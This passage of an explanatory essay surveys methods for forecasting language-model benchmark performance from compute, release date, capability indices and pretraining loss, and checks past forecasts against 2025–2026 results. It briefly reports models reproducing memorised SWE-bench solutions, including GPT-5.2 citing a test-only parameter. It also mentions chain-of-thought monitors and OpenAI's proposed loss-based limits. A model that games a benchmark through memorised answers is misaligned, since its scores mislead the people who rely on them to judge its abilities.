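Taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), undoes the sigmoid. For models A and B, this gives about 1 and 2 on the easy benchmark and −2 and 0 on the hard one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, model A's capability is 1 and model B's is 2. That one-unit difference raises the log-odds on the hard benchmark by 2, so its slope is 2. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals model B's capability, 2.

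If a third model was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 88%, the log-odds of that score are 2, and solving 2 × (capability − 2) = 2 gives a capability of 3. The formula then predicts a score of 95% on the easy benchmark. A chain of overlapping results can therefore connect models with no benchmark in common.

The easy benchmark's difficulty of 0 and slope of 1 were arbitrary choices. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 also preserves the scores if the slopes are divided by 10. Multiplying by 10 and then adding 100 puts the models at 110 and 120 and the benchmarks at 100 and 120, with slopes of 0.1 and 0.2, and all four predicted scores are unchanged. Data can't determine where zero is or how large a unit should be, so someone has to choose.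 Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The example fits perfectly because it has four scores and four free parameters. Adding a third model with results on both benchmarks would give six scores for five parameters, allowing the first real check of the fit. Ho and colleagues had about five scores for each parameter they estimated.

### The current index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a later version of the index with a different zero point and unit. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and any other model's uncertainty range is relative to them. In a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 has 150 with no range, while Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.9 with a range from 146.6 to 152.6, which includes 150, so the scores don't show which of the two was better.

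The new version also treats errors differently. It assumes that actual scores scatter around the prediction μ with a standard deviation of

2σ × √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ depends on the benchmark. The scatter equals σ at a predicted score of 50% and about 0.28σ at 2%. A miss of three points therefore counts for more near the floor than in the middle, as it should.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. An online essay, *General capability*, objects that benchmark results may establish only which model is better, not by how much. The worked example supports this objection. If another rising curve replaced the sigmoid, the three models would keep their order, but the gap between the first two might no longer equal the gap between the last two.

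This matters most to people who use the index to measure whether progress is speeding up. A forecaster can use any scale on which the trend with compute is simple and continues. The straight lines within families are some evidence that the scales in use meet this condition, though Ho and colleagues could check their scale on only three Llama families with four models each.

### What one number leaves out

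The single capability explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. A forecaster using the index to predict one developer's coding scores should check how past predictions for that developer missed and correct for it.

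A pooled score can still predict performance better than a typical single benchmark. Ho and colleagues used theirs to predict METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The pooled score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A few single benchmarks did better, but with at most 13 models each.

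The estimates also depend on some fairly accidental features of the data:

- *How people divide up benchmarks.* If someone splits a benchmark into two halves and enters both, it gets twice the weight, although no question has changed.
- *New benchmarks.* Most results on the hardest ones are near zero, where the sigmoid is flat. Ho and colleagues think this makes their difficulty look greater than it is.
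- *Guessing.* The basic formula runs from 0% to 100%. A model that guesses on a test with four options scores 25%, which the formula treats as a modest level of capability.

Contamination, meaning that a model has trained on benchmark questions, is harder to deal with. If it affects one benchmark in ten, the other nine dilute its effect on the capability score. But developers pay most attention to the same popular benchmarks, and if a model has seen questions from several of them, its score will be too high and so will every prediction made from it. Ho and colleagues avoided models that developers had heavily tuned for one benchmark, which helps only when the problem is confined to a single benchmark. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination.

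### Forecasting a model before anyone trains it

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set out to predict models that do not exist yet. Instead of summarising the scores first and looking for a trend with compute afterwards, they fit both links together. Each hidden skill depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

skill = family intercept + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D).

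The last term lets the benefit of extra data vary with model size. A benchmark's score depends on a weighted sum of the skills, which is passed through either a sigmoid or a more flexible increasing curve learned by a small neural network.

The β values are the same for every family and only the intercept differs, so one small model is enough to estimate a new family's intercept. If that model's skill is 0.3 above what the shared formula gives, the forecaster adds 0.3 to the predictions for the family's larger models.

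The data covered 30 model families and 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. For each test family, the researchers included only the smallest model in the fit and predicted the larger models' scores. This is a much fairer test of forecasting than using a large model's scores on other benchmarks to predict the missing one. Sloth often had smaller errors than the alternatives, including one that predicted principal components from compute.

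It is less clear that the hidden skills explain the improvement. A version that used N and D in the same way but fitted each benchmark separately, with no shared skills, had similar or only somewhat larger errors. Much of the improvement may therefore come from treating model size and data as separate inputs. Shared skills do make it possible to predict scores on another benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the skills of Llama 3 70B without using any of its results, then converted them into a HumanEval score with a curve fitted to other models. The predicted score was reasonably close to the actual one.

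The shared slopes are the riskiest assumption. Ho and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each of their three Llama families, and a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by 0.41 for the first Llama models, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. Over a hundredfold increase, capability would rise by 0.92 at the Llama 2 rate and 0.55 at the Llama 3.1 rate. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model that starts at 50% would reach 86% with the larger gain and 75% with the smaller. These slopes are uncertain because each family has four models, but such a difference could not be detected from a single small model. The link between compute and capability can also change as training methods change.

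| Method | Scores it needs | What it needs to forecast an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | A nearly complete table | Planned compute, and enough smaller models to fit the family's line |
| Ho and colleagues | At least four benchmarks per model | A separate trend for capability |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Leaderboard results for many families | Planned size and data, and usually one smaller model from the family |

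### Components need not be abilities

Maia Polo and colleagues named their three skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. They found that reasoning depended mostly on model size, knowledge responded strongly to both size and data, and instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following. These findings are plausible, but they depend on how the researchers chose to describe the skills.

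Suppose one analyst describes models by their maths and language skills, and another by the sum and the difference of the two. The second analyst can adjust the weights in every formula and get the same predictions, so accuracy on benchmarks cannot show which description is right. Maia Polo and colleagues pick the version that is easiest to interpret, a standard practice in psychology, and they call their names for the skills subjective. Instruction following merged with the other skills when they used two skills instead of three, and their interpretation of it no longer held when they used four. The other two skills were more stable.

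None of this makes the forecasts worse, but it becomes a problem when someone treats a component called "reasoning" as a measurement of reasoning and draws conclusions about untested tasks.

### Size under another name

Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that capability scores often fail this standard because they mostly reflect model size. Kearns analyzed results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In every run, the first principal component accounted for at least 73% of the variation in results. In one typical run, parameter count alone explained 53% of the variation in that component.

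This objection is weaker against forecasting than against measurement. A surrogate variable has to be related to scale, or nobody could predict it from compute. It would be useless only if it measured nothing but scale, and the same study gives good evidence against that, since parameter count alone was far worse than principal components at predicting performance on a new task.

Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model that differs from principal components in two ways. Parameter count can influence the capabilities directly, though language models of equal size can still differ. Each task also has its own error term, so an oddly worded prompt or a contaminated task has less effect on the capability estimates. Principal components have no such term and treat all variation as shared.

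To compare the methods, Kearns held out each task in turn and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. A regression fitted to the lowest-scoring 80% of models then predicted the top 20%'s scores on the held-out task. The errors are on the log-odds scale, after a correction for guessing.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
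| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test does not account for both methods predicting the same tasks. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is also not significant. One task, on working out when someone could have visited a place, accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. Without it, the averages are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components. These results are weak evidence for Kearns's conclusion that the structured model generalises better.

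The study's claim about a general ability factor has a similar weakness. In a standard factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns infers that the single dominant factor was an illusion produced by model size. But a version that used log-odds and left out size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because the scores were converted to log-odds, not because the structured model accounted for size.

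The 4,395 models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would, because public leaderboards contain many variants of the same base models. An earlier factor analysis of the same leaderboard, which Kearns describes, removed redundant entries, cutting 3,862 to 591, whereas the new study dropped only models with incomplete results. Since all 19 tasks are multiple-choice questions from one collection, the other 18 are unusually good predictors of the one held out. Errors are likely to be larger when predicting performance on long software tasks from exam questions.

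## Whether compute keeps predicting capability as training methods change

A forecast that uses a capability score first predicts the score from training compute, then predicts benchmark performance from the score. Either step can fail, but new training methods mainly put the first at risk.

Suppose a new method adds 0.5 to every model's capability without using more compute. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model that would have scored 50% now scores 73%. A forecast from compute that uses an old fit will be 23 points too low. A forecast from the model's scores on other benchmarks will still be right, because the new method raised those scores too. The link from capability to benchmark score can fail for other reasons, such as developers training on the benchmark's questions or evaluators changing how they run it.

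### More capability from the same compute

Developers can raise benchmark scores without a matching rise in pretraining compute, for example by choosing better data or by using distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model's compute figure normally leaves out the larger model's compute.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took only about 18% more training compute than DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining. R1's METR time horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 18 for V3, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

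Longer reasoning at answer time uses no training compute. On SWE-rebench, a leaderboard of software tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved nearly twice as many tasks in its high-effort mode as in its standard one.

These methods add up. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with its capabilities index.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOPs) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
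| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 20 points more than Qwen2-72B with about 1.4 times as much compute, and 19 points more than GPT-4 with about a fifth as much. If newer models like this one learned from the outputs of larger models, these totals understate the compute behind them. Even so, a line fitted to compute and capability in 2023 or 2024 would have predicted their scores badly. Extra compute doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took over seven times as much compute as GPT-5, but its index score is slightly lower, at 147.4 compared with 150.

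### The best score at each level of compute

Models with the same pretraining can score very differently, so a forecaster might estimate only how high good models score at each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses existing results for about 5,000 models and new tests of more than 2,000 others. Its six benchmarks include tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the hardest competition problems from the MATH dataset.

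The upper boundary was fitted with quantile regression. Ordinary regression puts a curve through the middle of the data, while quantile regression can put it where a chosen share of the data, here 98%, falls below. It does this by penalizing errors unequally. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total penalty, and a model one point below adds 0.02. With 100 models, the total is smallest when two are above the curve and 98 are below, because the penalty removed by raising the curve slightly (2 × 0.98 per point) then equals the penalty added (98 × 0.02 per point). The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs it reaches 83% on instruction following and 54% on the MATH problems.

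Fitting the curve to the single highest score at each level would have made it depend on flukes. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The highest score also tends to rise as people submit more models, even if the models are no better on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested how long the boundary lasts by splitting the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others each covered three months, up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary in one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below it. On four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard), this share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many newer models exceeded the old boundary, especially in the earliest comparison. The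 same happened to a lesser degree on instruction following.

The 2-point margin is less strict than it sounds. If every new model falls below the boundary, the error is 2 points no matter how far below they fall, so this measure cannot detect a boundary that is much too high. The error is also 2 points if 4% of new models exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. Zhang and colleagues also report the average penalty from the fit, which does depend on distance and stayed fairly steady on the same four benchmarks.

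The periods also share most of their base models. In the study's counts for early 2025, which leave out rarely used bases, about 89% of models came from a base that also appears in the counts for the previous quarter. So the comparison mainly tests whether new post-training moved the boundary for old base models, and is a much weaker test of new pretraining data. It also covers only the range of compute that both periods share, so it does not test extrapolation to larger models.

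The new evaluations test pretraining better because they include later families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and run to March 2026. On most tasks, the best of these models still scored below the old boundaries. The exceptions were mainly on MATH, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute.

Over longer periods, the boundary at a fixed model size moved a lot. In a separate fit to size and date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest models, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the rise came from extra compute, because developers trained later models of this size on more data. Even so, stability from one quarter to the next does not show that the boundary will be stable over several years.

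Zhang and colleagues fit scores directly to compute, without a surrogate variable, so their fit tests the link from compute to surrogate and the link from surrogate to score together. If the boundary holds, both links have probably held, unless changes in the two cancelled out. If it moves, the fit alone doesn't show which link changed.

The MATH boundary probably moved because post-training improved maths in particular. A general rise in capability should have moved the boundaries for the other benchmarks too, but most of them did not move. A forecaster using a single general capability score would have missed this maths-specific improvement.

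The same study drew boundaries for principal components of the six benchmarks. The first three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute, and the other two were almost flat. Compute is therefore probably a poor predictor of any benchmark that depends heavily on those two. This is consistent with results for leading models, including closed ones, whose scores rose with compute on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond but not on MATH or a mock version of the AIME competition.

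### Faster progress since 2024

A model's release date, a common substitute for undisclosed compute, reflects both growing compute and better methods. It works only while the two together raise capability at a steady rate.

Epoch AI tested whether the rate of improvement had changed, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted the 17 models that set a new record on the index with a single straight line and with two connected lines that could meet at any date. The best fit was two lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Extending the earlier slope from that date would have underestimated the record at the end of 2025 by about 12 points.

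The bend scored better on two standard measures that penalise extra constants. When Epoch AI resampled the data, it scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the change are less certain. The 90% ranges are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI did not try a smooth exponential, which would mean that progress had been accelerating all along. The bend also comes at the end of a slow period, in which the record rose by only about 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

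Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A trend over time cannot separate the effects of these methods from those of faster growth in compute. The earlier table gives some reason to think methods mattered a great deal, because the index rose by about 14 points a year from Qwen2-72B to Kimi K2 Thinking, nearly as fast as the overall record, with little extra compute.

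Anthropic checks for departures from the trend with its own version of the index. This version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and reported a slope of about 13.6 points a year in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

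The size of this acceleration depends on where the bend is placed. Anthropic estimates that the new slope is 1.86 times the old one with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with the bend at Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends largely on two models released two months apart. Anthropic attributes the jump to human research, but outsiders do not know how much compute was used to train Mythos Preview. It could be above the line because of better methods or because its training run was much larger.

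### Six routes to a forecast

In their February 2025 paper on AI agents, Pimpale and colleagues compared compute and release date as predictors of benchmark scores. They predicted scores from each one directly, through the first principal component of other benchmark results, and through Elo, a rating based on people's votes. The two indirect methods used a straight line to predict the principal component or Elo, then a sigmoid to predict the benchmark score from it. The predictions were for frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model or every model with less compute.

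They backtested the six routes on 38 models and the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each route to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error on frontier models, in percentage points.

| | From compute | From release date |
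|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted benchmark performance better than compute did whenever the prediction went through a capability score. A second test started from the measured capability score, to isolate the error in predicting benchmark performance from capability. That error was 6.8 points for the principal component and 8.0 for Elo. This test covered all the models, not only the frontier, but comparing it with the table still suggests that compute was a poor predictor of Elo. Estimating Elo from compute more than doubled the error, while estimating it from release date added little.

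These backtests are a limited guide to a forecast made a year ahead, because there are few frontier models and some test windows covered only two months. At least one result in the data is also suspicious. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest rating of the 38 models but scored 1% on MATH, below the 3% of the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen2.5-72B may not have given its answers in the expected format.

Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their real forecasts, although the principal component had done slightly better. Almost all leading models had an Elo rating, but some lacked the benchmark results needed to compute the component.

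However, the rating was a questionable proxy for performance on agent tasks. GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) had ratings of 1285 and 1284, so a curve that predicts scores from ratings would give them nearly the same score. With the same simple set-up, GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 33%.

### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues predicted what the best models would score in January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median prediction from a survey of 421 people.

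| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, tuned set-up | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

RE-Bench gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for the level of human experts. The recorded 1.13 covers five of its seven tasks.

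The forecast for SWE-bench Verified with a tuned set-up was 6 points too high, which is good for a prediction made 11 months ahead. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low even for a tuned set-up. The best RE-Bench score when the survey began was about 0.6, so the forecast included only about a quarter of the improvement that followed. The survey median was much closer than the forecast on RE-Bench but slightly worse on Cybench.

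The forecast for SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up was 54%. The benchmark's developers use a similar set-up, running all models in the same minimal agent, which can only type commands into a terminal. Software developer Simon Willison reported their February 2026 results, in which Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. Anthropic had released that model in November 2025, so it was available by the forecast date. The set-ups differ in detail, but the forecast was clearly much too low.

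Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with a simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that tuning the set-up would make a similar difference in 2026, but the actual gap was about 4 points. Developers had probably trained the models to do much of the planning and checking that a tuned set-up used to supply.

The predicted dates erred in the same direction, with two of the three too late. Pimpale and colleagues expected tuned agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. This was about right, since insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from April, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. They expected simple agents to reach 90% in January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97% with a minimal agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). They expected a score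 of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, and it came about a year early. That was within their 95% range, but the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to test the forecast much.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because the forecasts left out the new models trained to reason for longer before answering. Most of the misses fit that warning, but it is harder to tell which link caused them. One could test the link from Elo to score by putting the actual ratings of late-2025 models into the fitted curve, but Elo ratings are relative to the other models in the pool, which has changed since the curve was fitted.

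### When the benchmark changes

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which forecasters overestimated end-of-2025 performance. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports a similar overestimate, with a predicted score of 85% by mid-2025 and an actual best score of 74.5%.

Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions because a function has the wrong name. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%.

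OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which means the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not.

Familiarity with the solutions likely explains part of Claude Opus 5's later score of 97%. If that score covers all 500 original tasks, the model failed only 15 and so must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Vals AI may also have used corrected tests, and stronger models may be better at guessing what a test expects. Familiarity with the solutions would raise the score without a matching rise in general capability.

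Evaluators can also affect how capability translates into benchmark scores by changing how they run the test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a February 2026 upgrade to its agent software, test environments and token limits raised scores significantly. A forecaster who combined results from before and after the upgrade would see gains that came partly from it rather than from better models.

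Switching benchmarks is not an easy fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

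## Using loss to judge how far frontier models have come

Benchmarks become saturated or turn out to be faulty, but developers can keep measuring loss on the same text for years. Some researchers have therefore tried to judge a model's general ability from its loss. The second stage of such a forecast predicts what a model with a given loss can do, rather than its score on one test.

### Extending GPT-3's benchmark scores

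An early attempt, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), still used benchmarks, but many at once. The paper estimated how much compute it would take to bring successors of GPT-3 close to the maximum score on the tests in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes but trained all of them on 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, this was more data than was efficient for the small models, so they were unusually good for their size. Plotting score against size would therefore have understated the benefit of scaling. Finnveden instead fitted scores to validation loss, then used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate the size, data and compute needed to reach each loss. This relies on the usual assumption that models with equal loss do equally well whatever their size, which Du and colleagues later found to be roughly true within one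 training recipe.

The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, each of which Finnveden rescaled so that guessing scored 0 and an estimated maximum scored 1. Most categories then improved in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the loss. Scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a reasoning test whose questions people had written to fool earlier models, instead stayed flat before they rose. Finnveden could not tell from the data where the other lines would bend, and so fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, expecting the lines to overestimate scores above 90% and the sigmoids to give slight underestimates.

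Near-maximum scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough. A model with near-maximum scores could probably automate customer service and routine assistant work, but not most jobs. This claim about automation was a judgement about how much the benchmarks mean and was not based on any curve.

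Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, provided a first check. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found that PaLM's average score was right on the trend. The model did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and worse on question answering and completing passages. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from PaLM's size and data. The check therefore tested both stages together, and their errors could have cancelled out. Google had also improved its training methods since GPT-3, so a result on the trend was slightly disappointing.

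A second problem was that DeepMind's Chinchilla study had just shown that OpenAI's scaling laws recommended too little data, so developers could reach a given loss with less compute than Finnveden had assumed. Finnveden could not simply switch to the Chinchilla curves, because DeepMind had measured loss on different text and split it into tokens differently. When Finnveden added GPT-4 in 2023, its average score was again on the trend, though OpenAI had published results for only four of the benchmarks.

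The extrapolation held up fairly well for average scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* describes backtests of a similar method, in which average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard were also fairly predictable. It was harder to judge what a strong model could do this way. By 2022, scores on many of the original benchmarks were close to the maximum, and Finnveden expected newer, harder benchmarks to be more informative.

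### From loss to text that passes for human

In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which needs no benchmarks. It starts from a judge who reads a text token by token and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it.

Suppose a person wrote it. Each token is then, on average, slightly more probable under the true distribution of human text than under the model's. The average difference in log-probability is L − E, where L is the model's loss and E is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. An ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 therefore needs about

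ln(100) / (L − E)

tokens. If L − E is 0.01 nats, that is about 460 tokens. Halving the removable loss doubles the length, as Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, also explains.

Real judges are slower than ideal ones. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates the slowdown from an internal poll, which gave a median factor of 53. In the example, a human judge would need about 24,000 tokens, the length of two to three scientific papers. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's explanation of the approach, introduces the term k-performance for a model whose output a trained judge cannot tell from a person's up to length k.

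*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) explains that if a judge needs several papers to distinguish a model from a talented scientist, the model must have learned to do research about as well as the scientist, because occasional blunders would let the judge identify it sooner. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach the required loss.

The result is an upper bound on the compute needed. A model can outperform people at a task and still be easy to recognise as a model, for example by its style, so it may become useful long before it passes for human. Barnett personally estimated that transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society, would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOPs with 2022 algorithms, and at most about 10⁴⁰. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

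These ranges are wide because a small uncertainty about the judge produces a much larger one about compute. Epoch AI's poll put the human slowdown between about 10 and 290, with a 15% chance that it is lower and a 15% chance that it is higher. If the removable loss falls as compute to the power 0.15, close to the rate in the Chinchilla law, that range alone corresponds to almost ten orders of magnitude of compute. The method also depends on E, which forecasters estimate poorly even from carefully tuned models. At a loss of 1.75, moving E from 1.69 to 1.72 halves the removable loss, which doubles the length of text that passes for human.

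The reasoning is sound, and Sempere calls the approach elegant. But the bound is too loose to be much use for estimating dates, because almost any breakthrough at lower compute would be consistent with it.

### OpenAI's figures

No developer's own loss record was available for either forecast. OpenAI published one on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity (the same quantity as pretraining loss) of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He argues that log-perplexity is the best single guide to the models' general ability.

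| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

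(The probabilities are geometric means and assume natural logarithms.)

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the correct text e¹⁵⁰ times as much probability as GPT-4 does.

All these figures come from held-out code in OpenAI's internal codebase. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company uses a fixed snapshot, so the test does not change as its programmers write more code. Private code is also less likely than public text to appear in training data collected from the web.

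But loss on code is a narrow basis for claims about general intelligence, because training on more code lowers it whether or not the model improves at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that the training data of GPT-2 and GPT-3 makes their loss on code a poor guide to their abilities, and says that a comparison with modern models should use general text as well. The code figures were published because OpenAI relies on them most. They are therefore good evidence of what the company optimises, but weaker evidence that the same curve would appear on biology papers or legal documents.

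### Observing an ability and predicting it

The table pairs losses with abilities that people noticed after training. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes the same point in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

This is a much weaker relationship than a second-stage fit. A sigmoid for MMLU predicts a score for every loss, so the forecast's error can be measured. OpenAI's list has no curve between its entries and no way to derive the next one, and Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Almost any impressive advance would therefore fit the prediction. A proper test would require specifying the tasks and expected success rates before OpenAI trains a model with a loss of 0.70.

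The mathematics example is the most informative because it compares results on the same kind of task before and after a model upgrade. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to the model at about 0.76. The comparison does not isolate the cause, however. thezvi objects that many things improve over time, so lower loss and better mathematics could occur together without one explaining the other. OpenAI could test whether loss explains the improvement by giving base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and the same thinking time, then comparing their results.

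### Limits tied to loss

Pachocki also wants to use the measure to slow development. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow the first. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

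Judging progress is urgent because AI could start improving its own pretraining. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could conceivably see a sudden run of discoveries, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027, and that monitoring would not keep up. OpenAI's loss already fell steeply in 2026. The company attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

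The unpredictability of new abilities is a reasonable argument for a limit on loss. Developers cannot write a specific test for an ability nobody foresees, but they can still agree to stop at a general level of ability. Loss also has an advantage over training compute because it falls when algorithms improve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. A limit on compute could therefore miss most of the progress since GPT-4.

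The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal sets no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that it also leaves open who would verify that developers had reached a milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes.

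Pachocki conceded four weaknesses in advance:

- Developers use different training data and different test sets, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, above all reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach.
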